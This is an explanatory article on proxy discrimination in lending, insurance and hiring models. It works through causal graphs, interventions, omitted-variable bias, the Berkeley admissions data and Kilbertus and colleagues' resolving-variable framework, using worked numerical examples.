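# Proxy discrimination in predictive models and the causal methods for removing it

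## Protected attributes, proxies and causal graphs

Proxy discrimination occurs when a decision rule or predictive model treats people differently by race, sex or a similar characteristic without using that characteristic directly. The rule or model instead uses a proxy, which is other information correlated with the characteristic. The problem arises where statistical models set prices or sort applicants, especially in lending, insurance and hiring. Since about 2017, some machine-learning research has described it with causal graphs, which are diagrams showing which variables affect which others.

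A lender might delete race from its loan records before training a model to predict repayment, but keep a score for each applicant's neighbourhood. If people of different races tend to live in different neighbourhoods, the score still carries information about race, and the model can use it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives a similar example of a bank whose system, trained on twenty years of data that don't include skin colour, ends up predicting default from postcode. The lender can't simply remove every feature like this, because a feature that reveals group membership may also be relevant to repayment.

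Until September 2017, the US student lender Earnest used the average default rate at an applicant's college in its model for refinancing student loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in its *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the company, alleged that this input produced a disparate impact (unequal results from a rule that looks neutral) because it was more likely to disadvantage Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million in a 2025 settlement that also covered several other complaints about its lending.

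### What counts as a proxy

A protected attribute, written A below, is a characteristic that a decision is not supposed to be based on. Law and ethics determine which characteristics qualify. For US lending, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the federal consumer-finance regulator, covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of certain consumer rights. The rule lets a lender use age, within limits, as a variable in a statistical credit score but none of the others, so a lender who deletes the race column is doing what the law requires.

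The model predicts the outcome Y, here repayment. Its output is the predictor R, which is also a variable because the model computes it from its inputs. Those inputs, called features, include the proxy P, and X stands for any other feature. A predictor trained without the protected attribute A as an input is called an unaware predictor.

Writers agree much less about the definition of a proxy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) defines proxies as features that correlate with protected attributes, either individually, like the name on a résumé, or in combination, like a browsing history. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) contrasts this broad definition with a narrower one from the US Federal Reserve, under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because of its association with the group. Suppose the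 lender's neighbourhood score predicts repayment partly because some districts have lost their main employer, which hurts residents of every race. The score is then a proxy under the broad definition but not under the Federal Reserve's. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, objects that under the narrow definition the same feature could be a proxy when the target is default but not when the target is something else.

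Someone also has to judge that a correlated feature is an unacceptable channel for the protected attribute before it counts as a proxy. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, yet Sharma notes that the industry has agreed they raise no problem of disparate treatment (deciding by the protected attribute itself or by a stand-in for it). In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) build this judgement into their definition. They define a proxy as a variable that the protected attribute affects, directly or through other variables, and that someone has chosen to label a proxy. In practice they mean something observable and strongly correlated with A that should not influence the prediction.

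They also have a practical reason for keeping A and P apart. Nobody can run a randomized trial that assigns people a race, and it is hard to say what changing one person's race would mean. Changing the name on an application or the neighbourhood score in a file is much easier to define and carry out.

### Graphs and equations

Neighbourhood and savings might be correlated because where people live affects how much they can save, or because something else affects both. A causal graph shows which of these explanations one believes. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. Following the arrows must never lead from a variable back to itself. A directed path is a route on which all the arrows point the same way, such as A → P → X.

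Whether one variable affects another "directly" depends on which variables the graph includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. Adding local wages between neighbourhood and savings, for example, may replace one arrow with two. Omitting an arrow is also a claim, and often a stronger one than drawing it. Someone who draws no arrow from A to Y is asserting that group membership affects repayment only through other variables in the graph.

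Mediators and confounders in a causal graph matter especially for proxies. A mediator lies on a directed path from one variable to another and passes on the effect of the first to the second. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated beyond any effect of one on the other. If group membership affects where people live, and where they live affects their savings, then neighbourhood is a mediator between group and savings. If group membership also affects savings by another route, it confounds neighbourhood and savings, so the two would be correlated even if neighbourhood had no effect on savings.

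Structural equations add quantities to the arrows. There is one equation for each variable, giving its value in terms of its direct causes. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill, with settings from 0 (off) to 3 (high):

- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Unlike ordinary algebraic equations, these run in one direction only, from cause to effect. The gas produces the flame, so rearranging the first equation to put the gas level on the left would make its causal claim false. Outside such simple examples, each equation also has a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects the variable. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that the noise terms are independent of one another. Given the values of the noise terms, one can compute the variables in order, starting with those that have no causes in the graph.

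The graph also includes the predictor, R. Kilbertus and colleagues draw R with arrows coming in from its inputs and none going out. Leaving out the outgoing arrows is a simplification, since a refused loan may well affect someone's later savings, but it is reasonable for studying one round of decisions.

### Seeing a value and setting it

When air pressure falls, the mercury in a barometer drops and, shortly afterwards, a storm arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* uses this as an example of a spurious regularity, because the drop reliably precedes the storm without causing it. The drop is therefore evidence of a coming storm when someone merely observes it, but not when someone forces the mercury down by hand.

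The notation do(P = p) denotes the second case, an intervention that sets P to the value p. The intervention replaces the equation for P with P = p and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, it removes every arrow into P. In the grill example, suppose the gas is on high but a cook fixes the flame at low by some outside means. The meat comes out rare because the flame affects the meat, but the gas stays on high because the flame doesn't affect the gas. Merely seeing a low flame on a normally working grill, by contrast, would be good evidence that the gas was low.

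When the lender conditions on P = p, it looks at the applicants who have neighbourhood score p, along with their other typical traits, including their group. The intervention do(P = p) sets everyone's score to p, regardless of group, and the variables that the score affects change accordingly.

The two can give very different answers. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, imagine a system that decides which teachers to fire. Half the schools are in high-income neighbourhoods, where 80% of classes start the year with high scores, and half are in low-income neighbourhoods, where 80% start with low scores. The chances of being fired are as follows.

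| School's neighbourhood | Class starts low | Class starts high |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 1% | 2% |
| High-income | 25% | 6.75% |

Among teachers who in fact have low-scoring classes, four in five work in low-income neighbourhoods. Their overall firing rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.8%. For teachers with high-scoring classes, the same calculation is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6.75%, which is also 5.8%. By these overall rates, having a low-scoring class appears to make no difference to a teacher's chance of being fired.

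If an intervention gave every teacher a low-scoring class, the schools would stay where they are, half in each kind of neighbourhood, and the firing rate would be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 25% = 13%. If it gave every teacher a high-scoring class, the rate would be about 4.4%. Being assigned a low-scoring class therefore roughly triples the risk of being fired. The observed rates don't show this because school location is a confounder. Low-scoring classes are mostly in the neighbourhoods where the system rarely fires anyone.

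Most fairness criteria proposed before 2017 use only observed data. Demographic parity requires the predictor R to be statistically independent of the protected attribute A. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires R to be independent of A among people with the same actual outcome Y. Anyone with joint data on R, A and Y can check both criteria without a causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues call such criteria observational. Hardt and colleagues call them oblivious and consider this partly a strength, because outsiders often have only a company's scores, and because going beyond such criteria requires assumptions about the features that people may dispute.

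### A small lending example

Kilbertus and colleagues use a linear model in which A affects both P and X, and P affects X. If we assign a coefficient to each effect and add repayment as a variable, we get a lending example small enough to solve by hand.

| Variable | Meaning | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Group membership | no causes in the graph |
| P | Neighbourhood score | P = A + N_P |
| X | Savings | X = A + 0.5P + N_X |
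| Y | Repayment | Y = X + noise |
| R | The lender's prediction of Y | a function of the inputs the lender chooses |

A, N_P and N_X are independent of one another, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise in Y is independent of all three and also has mean 0. Every quantity is measured relative to its population average, so negative savings means savings below average.

The arrow A → P means that group membership affects where people live. P → X means that neighbourhood affects savings, perhaps through local wages. A → X covers every other way group membership affects savings, such as inheritance. Repayment depends on savings and luck, an assumption that is much too simple for real credit data but makes the accurate predictor obvious.

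Group membership is a category, and A is a number here only to keep the arithmetic simple. For two equally large groups, A could be +1 for one and −1 for the other, which also gives mean 0 and variance 1. The groups would then be two units apart, so the average gap between them would be twice any figure given per unit of A.

What should the lender predict? The noise in Y is unrelated to everything else, so once the lender knows an applicant's savings, neither the neighbourhood score nor the group helps. The predictor with the smallest average squared error is R = X. To see how it depends on group membership, substitute the equation for P into the equation for X:

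R = X = A + 0.5(A + N_P) + N_X = 1.5A + 0.5N_P + N_X

In a linear model, each directed path contributes the product of its coefficients. The path A → X contributes 1 and A → P → X contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the prediction changes by 1.5 for each one-unit change in A.

For example, an applicant with A = 1, N_P = 0.4 and N_X = −0.2 has a neighbourhood score of 1.4 and savings of 1 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.5, so the lender predicts 1.5. If A changes to 0 while the noise terms and the neighbourhood score stay fixed, savings fall by 1 to 0.5, which is the effect through A → X. If the neighbourhood score also responds, it drops to 0.4 and savings fall by the remaining 0.5 to 0.

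R = X uses neither A nor P, so a lender who had deleted both columns would arrive at the same predictor, with the 1.5 intact. All of the 1.5 is objectionable if group membership should have no influence on the prediction, but only the 0.5 is at issue if the complaint is about neighbourhood. Kilbertus and colleagues formalize this narrower complaint as proxy discrimination, which occurs when the distribution of R changes as an intervention sets P to a different value. Under do(P = p), savings become A + 0.5p + N_X, so raising everyone's neighbourhood score by one unit raises the average prediction by 0.5, even though the lender never uses the score.

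## How a model recovers a protected attribute that was left out

A model trained without race can still use it, even if no step in the model guesses anyone's race. If knowing race would improve the predictions and the remaining inputs are correlated with race, training for accuracy can lead the model to weight those inputs partly as substitutes for it.

An accurate unaware predictor estimates the average outcome among people who share the same features, written E[Y | X = x]. In this formula X stands for everything the model receives as input, including any proxy. Suppose the lender's records hold 100 past borrowers with features x, 80 from one group and 20 from another. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second repaid, then 72 + 12 = 84 of the 100 repaid, and the lender predicts 84% for the next applicant with those features. The lender can get this figure by counting repayments, without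 knowing who belonged to which group. But 84% is also 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%, and the same split works for any features and any number of groups:

E[Y | X = x] = Σₐ E[Y | X = x, A = a] × Pr(A = a | X = x)

(Pr means probability; P is the proxy.) The first factor on the right is the prediction that a lender who knew the applicant's group would make. The second is that group's share of the people with these features. So the unaware predictor is an average of the group-specific predictions, weighted by these shares.

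Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) use this identity in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* to explain how an insurer that ignores gender can still price by it. They stress that the inference is implicit, so it happens even if the insurer has never collected gender. If the features reveal the group completely, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, and the unaware predictor gives everyone the same prediction as a model that used A openly.

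### Two conditions

The weights only do damage in some circumstances. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, give two conditions that must hold together:

- X carries information about A.
- A still predicts Y among people who have the same X.

If X carries no information about A, the weights are the same for every applicant. Each prediction is still an average over groups, but an applicant's features don't shift it towards any one group's prediction. If instead A adds nothing to the prediction once X is known, the group-specific predictions for a given x are all equal, so their average is the same however well the features reveal the group.

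With two groups, Abootalebi and colleagues write the effect as a product. When a feature changes slightly, the unaware prediction changes partly because each group's own prediction changes. The rest of the change is the proxy effect:

(change in the probability of belonging to group 1) × (difference between the two groups' predictions)

The product is zero if either factor is zero.

The lender's predictor R = X passes this test. Savings carry a lot of information about group membership, but once they are known, the group adds nothing to the prediction. Kilbertus and colleagues would still find proxy discrimination in R = X, because intervening on the neighbourhood score changes the prediction. Under the account in this section, a feature that A has influenced is objectionable only if it gets extra weight because it stands in for A.

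### The smokers

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented health insurance portfolio. X is whether someone smokes, A is their gender, and Y is the number of claims.

| | Women | Men | Everyone | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 claims / 133 = 0.241 | 4 / 24 = 0.167 | 36 / 157 = 0.229 | 85% |
| Non-smokers | 28 / 131 = 0.214 | 48 / 301 = 0.159 | 76 / 432 = 0.176 | 30% |
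| Difference | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.053 | |

An insurer that ignores gender uses the "everyone" column and charges smokers for 0.053 more claims than non-smokers. But among women, smokers have only 0.027 more claims than non-smokers, and among men only 0.007 more. The overall difference is about twice the larger of these, so it can't be an average of the two.

Both conditions hold here. Smoking carries information about gender, since 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers are women. Gender also predicts claims when smoking status is known, because women claim more often than men among both smokers and non-smokers. Suppose the non-smokers kept their claim rates but 85% of them were women, as with smokers. Their overall rate would be 0.85 × 0.214 + 0.15 × 0.159, or about 0.205, and the difference from smokers would shrink from 0.053 to 0.024. More than half of the apparent effect of smoking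 therefore comes from the different mix of women and men.

Men who smoke lose the most per person. They make 0.167 claims each but pay for 0.229, largely because most smokers are women. Women who don't smoke make 0.214 claims each but pay for 0.176. Women as a whole cause 53.6% of the claims and pay 47.8% of the cost.

Lindholm and colleagues still call the result indirect discrimination against women, because the unaware price shifts the extra cost of insuring women onto smokers, who are mostly women. If the insurer assumed the same share of women among smokers and non-smokers, the corrected rates would be 0.200 for smokers and 0.184 for non-smokers, and women would pay slightly less in total. Whether the unaware price should be compared with these corrected rates or with what each group costs depends on what one thinks insurance prices should do.

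Proxying can reverse a feature's apparent effect as well as exaggerate it. In the imagined example, 85% of non-smokers are women, and the non-smokers' rate is 0.205. If only 30% of smokers are women, the smokers' rate is 0.30 × 0.241 + 0.70 × 0.167, or about 0.189. An insurer that looked only at these overall rates would give smokers a discount, even though smoking still goes with more claims among women and among men.

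### The linear version

Economists call this effect omitted-variable bias. Let W be any single feature, and suppose the best linear prediction of Y from W and A is φW + κA, with every variable measured relative to its average. The weight on W when the model includes A is φ, and the weight on A is κ. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) uses this notation for audits that fit the model with and without A and compare the two weights on W.

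If the modeller leaves A out, the least-squares weight on W is Cov(Y, W) / Var(W). Substituting φW + κA for Y, plus an error unrelated to both variables, gives

weight on W = φ + κ × Cov(A, W) / Var(W)

The ratio Cov(A, W) / Var(W) is the slope of the best straight line for predicting A from W. For a yes/no feature such as smoking, it is the difference in group shares, 0.85 − 0.30, or about 0.54. The extra term vanishes if W and A are uncorrelated or if κ = 0, which are the linear versions of the two earlier conditions. When the model contains other features, the formula still works, but the ratio becomes the weight on W in a regression that predicts A from all the features.

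Now suppose the lender can't see savings and has only the neighbourhood score P. In the lending example X = A + 0.5P + N_X, so a lender who used both P and A would predict A + 0.5P. That means φ = 0.5 and κ = 1. Since P = A + N_P, the covariance of A and P is 1 and the variance of P is 2. Without A, the weight on P becomes

0.5 + 1 × 1/2 = 1

The unaware predictor is R = P, so the score has a weight of 1. Half of that weight reflects neighbourhood's effect on savings, and the other half arises because the score is evidence about the applicant's group. When two applicants from the same group have scores one unit apart, their expected repayments differ by 0.5, but the lender's predictions differ by 1.

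The weight of 1 gives the best linear prediction that the score alone allows, and a lender who replaced it with 0.5 would make larger errors on average. "Bias" here means only a departure from φ. Ordinary accuracy checks therefore don't catch the problem, and a lender with no wish to discriminate will produce it by doing the statistics properly.

Leaving out the protected attribute can also cause problems when a feature predicts the outcome differently in different groups. Gillis (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which the number of children an applicant has predicts default among white applicants but not among others. A lending model that excludes race must give this feature the same weight for everyone, and the weight will mostly fit white applicants because they are the majority in the data. Gillis argues that excluding race can therefore widen the gaps in loan prices.

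### Deleting the obvious proxy

The lender could respond by deleting the neighbourhood score as well, but in the example this makes its predictions much less accurate. Leaving aside the luck in repayment, which no feature predicts, the average squared error is 1 when the lender uses both A and P, 1.5 when it uses P alone, and 3.5 when it uses neither and predicts the same repayment for everyone. Deletion removes the half of P's weight that came from group membership, but also the half that came from P's own link to repayment.

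How much accuracy a model loses when a proxy is dropped depends on the feature. Lindholm and colleagues contrast native language with diabetes. In some places native language closely tracks ethnicity and has little direct bearing on insurance claims, so an insurer loses very little accuracy by dropping it. Diabetes also correlates with ethnicity in some populations, but it directly predicts health costs. Pope and Sydnor proposed a way to remove the proxy effect from such a variable while keeping it in the model, which preserves accuracy that deleting it would lose (*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, 2011).

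Deletion also often fails to hide the attribute because many weak predictors of it can be combined into a strong one. Suppose A has variance 1 and the lender has 20 features, each equal to A plus independent noise with variance 9. Each feature alone explains only 10% of the variance in A, so few people would call it a proxy. The average of all 20 has noise with variance 9/20 = 0.45, so it explains 1/1.45, or 69%. Deleting one feature lowers this to 68%. Real features overlap and differ in strength, so the exact figures will vary, but a modeller who checks features one at a time will still miss the combined signal.

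Gillis tested how well a model can recover protected characteristics by predicting each one from the remaining variables in the Boston Fed's HMDA dataset of mortgage applications. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.9 for marital status. Because the variables were mostly traditional ones, Gillis regards these results as a lower bound on what lenders with richer data could do. Gillis concludes that an algorithm can recover protected characteristics better than classic proxies such as zip codes do. Gillis also thinks that restricting a model to a short list of approved inputs doesn't solve the problem, since traditional inputs can themselves be proxies and the restriction makes the model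 much less accurate.

Ceccon and colleagues measured the strength of proxies in the same way, by how well the features jointly predict the attribute, and then tested their effect. In the training data, they changed labels from favourable to unfavourable for members of the disadvantaged group, such as women with a high income. They trained classifiers without fairness correction and tested them on data with the original labels. The gap in the table is the difference between the groups in how often the model recognised a positive case. A gap above zero means that it did so less often for the disadvantaged group.

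| Dataset | Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Gap with original labels | Gap with all such labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (chest X-rays) | Gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Crime (violent crime rates) | Race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Adult (income) | Gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment) | Race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

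Changing the labels makes the second condition hold, because group membership now predicts the training label even among people with the same features. When the features also revealed the group, the models reproduced the false labels for that group and the gap grew sharply. When the features revealed it poorly, the models couldn't lower predictions for that group alone, so they became worse at recognising positive cases in both groups and the gap hardly changed. Deleting proxies does work if enough of them are removed. Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one at a time, retraining after each removal, until the remaining features predicted the attribute no better than chance, and the false labels had less and less effect on the gap.

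Additional features usually make the group easier to recover, but they may also mean that knowing the group no longer improves the prediction. A lender who has only P can predict better by inferring A, but that gain disappears once the lender also has data on savings. According to Gillis, the effect of more data depends on why the characteristic was predictive. If race predicts default only because it stands in for wealth that the lender can't observe, better data on wealth makes race redundant. If a characteristic such as age affects future income, and so default, more directly, better data may only help the model reconstruct it.

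### Ethnicity from a name

Inferring race from names is a good test of how little information a model needs. The standard US method for estimating race when it hasn't been recorded is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames with the racial make-up of where a person lives. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, compared BISG with simply asking a language model.

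The main test used voter records from Florida and North Carolina, where voters report their own race. Dasanaike drew 10,000 people from each state, with 2,500 each recorded as White, Black, Hispanic and Asian. He gave six models each voter's full name and county and asked them to choose one of the categories, without worked examples or special training for the task. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was right for 83.8% of the Florida voters, compared with 68.2% for BISG. In North Carolina the figures were 83.5% and 68.9%. The difference was largest for Black voters in Florida. Gemini correctly identified 81.7% of them, and BISG 48.8%.

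Dasanaike's headline figure for the language models is slightly higher, at 84.7%, but it shouldn't be compared with the 68.2% because it comes from a separate sample of 300 Florida voters, on which BISG scored 79.8%. BISG was also at some disadvantage in the main test. It does best on White voters, who were only a quarter of the sample, and it used county figures, although it can use those for much smaller census blocks. The language models might have seen the voter files in training, but their accuracy was nearly the same in North Carolina, whose file is freely available online, and Florida, which requires a formal request.

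When Dasanaike withheld the county, Gemini's accuracy in Florida fell by one point, to 82.8%. Withholding the first name lowered it to 76.0%. A lender who removed location but kept applicants' names would therefore delete a widely recognised proxy and still leave almost all of the information in place.

Recovery is much less reliable where groups share names. On Lebanese voter records, Gemini identified the religious sect of 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics. Where names are informative, even a very small model is enough. Dasanaike trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, on 1,200 Florida records that Gemini had labelled. It correctly classified 79.7% of another 300 records.

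## Why conditioning on observed data is not enough

A lender who finds that deleting the protected attribute doesn't help might instead record it and check the model by comparing decisions for people from different groups who are otherwise alike. The best-known comparison of this kind is of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley.

### The Berkeley admissions data

In 1973 Berkeley admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and about 35% of the 4,321 women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell published these figures in *Science* in 1975 and looked at each department separately, because departments made their own decisions. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the numbers for the six largest departments.

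| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| 2 | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| 3 | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| 4 | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| 5 | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| 6 | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| Total | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women were admitted at higher rates than men in four of the six departments and at slightly lower rates in the other two. The overall gap arises because men and women applied to different departments. Just over half of the men applied to departments 1 and 2, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. When Freedman and colleagues recalculated the overall rates as if both sexes had applied to the departments in the same proportions, they got 39% for men and 43% for women.

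Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Totals can also hide a difference that appears within groups. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that hires 5 of 12 women and 5 of 12 men, so it satisfies demographic parity. For jobs with flexible hours, it hires a quarter of the applicants of each sex, but for the other jobs it hires three-quarters of the women and half of the men. The totals match only because most of the women apply for the flexible jobs, which are harder to get.

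The Berkeley recalculation uses the same arithmetic as the teacher-firing example, where averaging over school location gave the true effect of a low-scoring class. But department choice is a mediator, not a confounder like school location. It lies on the path from gender to admission, so holding it fixed removes one of the ways gender affects admission. Whether to remove it depends on the purpose of the comparison.

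Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees seemed fair on the whole, and that upbringing and schooling had already steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. This conclusion treats department choice as an acceptable reason for women's lower admission rate. It would be much less acceptable if some departments had advertised in ways that put women off or had a reputation for treating them badly, or if the university had underfunded the programmes that women preferred. Any of these could be true without changing the numbers in the table. The table also leaves out qualifications. If the women who applied to male-dominated departments were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates there would be a sign of discrimination.

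*Griggs v. Duke Power*, a US Supreme Court case, has a similar graph. The company required a high-school diploma for some better-paid jobs, so race affected who had a diploma and the diploma affected who got the job. The court counted the effect through this mediator as discrimination because the requirement shut out more minority applicants and the business didn't need it.

### Resolving variables

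Kilbertus and colleagues record this judgement in the causal graph by labelling some variables as resolving. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute A influences in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path runs from A to the predictor without passing through a resolving variable. The same definition applies to features, so a modeller can check them before building a model.

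At Berkeley, one path runs directly from gender to admission and another runs through department choice. If department choice is a resolving variable, only the direct path can be discriminatory, and it is right to compare men and women within departments (provided that nothing else, such as an applicant's home state, affects both department choice and admission). If department choice isn't resolving, both paths can be discriminatory, and comparing within departments misses the path through department choice.

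This standard is sceptical because every path from A is suspect until someone justifies it. Proxy discrimination is based on the opposite presumption, which Kilbertus and colleagues call benevolent, that a path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable someone has labelled a proxy.

The same predictor can meet one standard and fail the other. In the lending example, R = X depends on group membership through A → X and A → P → X. If everyone accepts savings as a resolving variable, R = X has no unresolved discrimination, because both paths pass through savings. It still has proxy discrimination, because neighbourhood affects savings. If neighbourhood is the resolving variable instead, the path A → X remains unresolved and accounts for 1 of the total effect of 1.5. With no resolving variables, the whole effect is unresolved.

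Choosing no resolving variables gives a causal counterpart of demographic parity. This criterion forbids any effect of A on R but allows the two to be correlated for other reasons. Making the outcome Y the only resolving variable gives a causal counterpart of equalized odds.

### Two graphs with the same data

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that observational criteria alone can't, in general, determine whether a predictor has unresolved discrimination, even when people have agreed on the resolving variables and however much data they have. Their Theorem 1 covers both the most accurate predictor and the most accurate one that satisfies equalized odds. The proof reinterprets two invented populations from Hardt and colleagues.

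In both populations, A is +1 for half the applicants and −1 for the rest. Y is +1 for applicants who repay and −1 for those who default. The lender records two features, X₁ and X₂. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a probability, so σ(2) is about 0.88 and σ(−2) is about 0.12. All noise is normal, with mean 0 and variance 1.

| | Income case | Profiling case |
|---|---|---|
| Main causal chain | A → X₁ → Y | A → Y → X₂ |
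| X₁ | A + 1 + noise with probability σ(2A), otherwise A − 1 + noise | A + X₂ |
| Y | +1 with probability σ(2X₁) | +1 with probability σ(2A) |
| X₂ | X₁ − A | Y + noise |
| Best predictor | R = X₁ | R = A + X₂ |

In the income case, group membership affects an applicant's income, X₁, but only income determines the chance of repayment. In the profiling case, group membership affects repayment other than through income. X₂ is something like a record of past financial activity, which reflects whether the person is a good payer. The best predictor combines that record with a bonus for one group and a penalty for the other.

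Two applicants, one from each group, both have X₂ = 0.5. The applicant with A = +1 gets R = 1.5, a 95% chance of repayment, and the applicant with A = −1 gets R = −0.5, a 27% chance. In the income case, the two applicants have different incomes, and income is what matters. In the profiling case, they have identical financial records, and the lender treats them differently because of their group.

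Now let X₁ be a resolving variable. In the income case, group membership reaches the predictor only through X₁, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the profiling case, the predictor uses A and X₂, and the paths A → R and A → Y → X₂ → R both avoid X₁. (A lender in the profiling case could read the same score off X₁, but only because X₁ there already has group membership added to it.)

The two sets of equations nevertheless produce the same data. A has the same distribution in both. For people with A = +1 in the profiling case, Y is +1 with probability 0.88, so R = A + Y + noise is centred on 2 with probability 0.88 and on 0 with probability 0.12. The equation for X₁ in the income case gives the same two centres with the same probabilities. For people with A = −1, the centres in both cases are −2 with probability 0.88 and 0 with probability 0.12.

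Repayment also depends on R and A in the same way in both cases. In the profiling case, the log-odds of repayment (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of repaying to the chance of defaulting) are 2A before the lender looks at the financial record. Seeing X₂ adds 2X₂, for a total of 2(A + X₂) = 2R, so the chance of repayment is σ(2R), as in the income case. Since X₁ = R and X₂ = R − A in both cases, the columns of the data have the same joint distribution in both.

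Any criterion that uses only this distribution must therefore give the same result in both cases, and collecting data on more applicants won't change that. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary on fairness in psychological testing, makes the general point that criteria based on association can't uncover the mechanisms behind unfairness, even with unlimited data.

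Enforcing equalized odds doesn't avoid the problem, because the best predictor that satisfies it is R = X₂ in both cases. In the profiling case, this predictor uses the financial record and ignores the group, which seems fair. In the income case, it is income minus A, so the lender raises one group's score and lowers the other's at any given income. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination".

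The two cases match only because some dependencies cancel exactly. A causal graph implies that certain variables are independent once others are known. Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no further independences, and both cases violate it. In the income case, A has an arrow into X₂, yet the two are independent among people with the same Y. In the profiling case, A has an arrow into Y, yet the two are independent among people with the same X₁. If X₁ were A + 1.1X₂ in the profiling case, A and Y would no longer be independent given X₁.

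Someone who assumes faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly, can use independence tests to narrow down the possible graphs. Sometimes this is enough to settle whether there is unresolved discrimination. Exact cancellation seems unlikely in data that nobody designed, but Kilbertus and colleagues point out that it arises naturally with predictors, since a person who designs a fair predictor is often trying to make one effect cancel another.

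### Regressing out the proxy

Kilbertus and colleagues warn that subtracting what a proxy predicts about a feature generally removes the wrong amount of the proxy's influence. For example, a lender who has decided that neighbourhood is a proxy might predict savings (X) from a neighbourhood score (P) and train the model on the remainder, X − E[X | P].

In the lending example, P = A + N_P and X = A + 0.5P + N_X. The lender who predicted repayment from the neighbourhood score alone gave the score a weight of 1. Predicting savings from the score gives the same slope, because repayment is savings plus luck. The cleaned feature is therefore X − P. It is uncorrelated with the neighbourhood score in the lender's records, so the cleaning appears to have worked.

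An intervention gives a different result. Under do(P = p), the cleaned feature becomes

A + 0.5p + N_X − p = A − 0.5p + N_X

Before the cleaning, raising everyone's neighbourhood score by one unit would have raised savings by 0.5. Now it lowers the cleaned feature by 0.5 on average, so the lender has reversed the effect of neighbourhood instead of removing it.

The applicant from the first section had a neighbourhood score of 1.4 and savings of 1.5, which gives a cleaned value of 0.1. If they had to live somewhere with a score of 0.4, their savings would fall to 1, but their cleaned value would rise to 0.6. A lender who used the cleaned feature as its prediction would therefore give them a higher prediction even though they had become poorer.

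The error comes from confusing two averages. E[X | P = p] is the average savings of people whose score is p, which here equals p. E[X | do(P = p)] is the average savings if everyone's score were set to p, which is only 0.5p. The other half of the observed slope comes from group membership, which the score partly predicts.

The observed slope would be correct if either of two arrows were missing:

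- Without A → P, the neighbourhood score would carry no information about the group, so there would be nothing to confound. It also wouldn't be a proxy in Kilbertus and colleagues' sense, since A wouldn't affect it.
- Without A → X, group membership would affect savings only through neighbourhood. The equation would be X = 0.5P + N_X, and the slope of X on P would be 0.5.

In this graph, regressing a proxy out of a feature works only if the protected attribute affects the feature solely through the proxy. That is a strong assumption when the proxy is neighbourhood and the feature is savings, because it means that groups in the same district cannot differ in inheritance, wages or anything else that affects savings.

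When both arrows are present, the lender can recover the correct coefficient on P, 0.5, by adding A to the regression. The lender must know each person's group to do this, but it can then subtract 0.5P without using A in the prediction.

This also relies on the graph being right. Suppose that savings affect where people live, and not the other way round:

- X = 1.5A + noise with variance 1.25
- P = 0.4A + 0.4X + noise with variance 0.8

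If the noise is normal here and in the original example, these equations produce the same distribution of data as the original ones. Regressing savings on P and A again gives a coefficient of 0.5 for P. But forcing someone's neighbourhood score to change would no longer change their savings, so R = X would have no proxy discrimination to remove. Assuming faithfulness doesn't help choose between the two graphs, because neither implies any independence among A, P and X.

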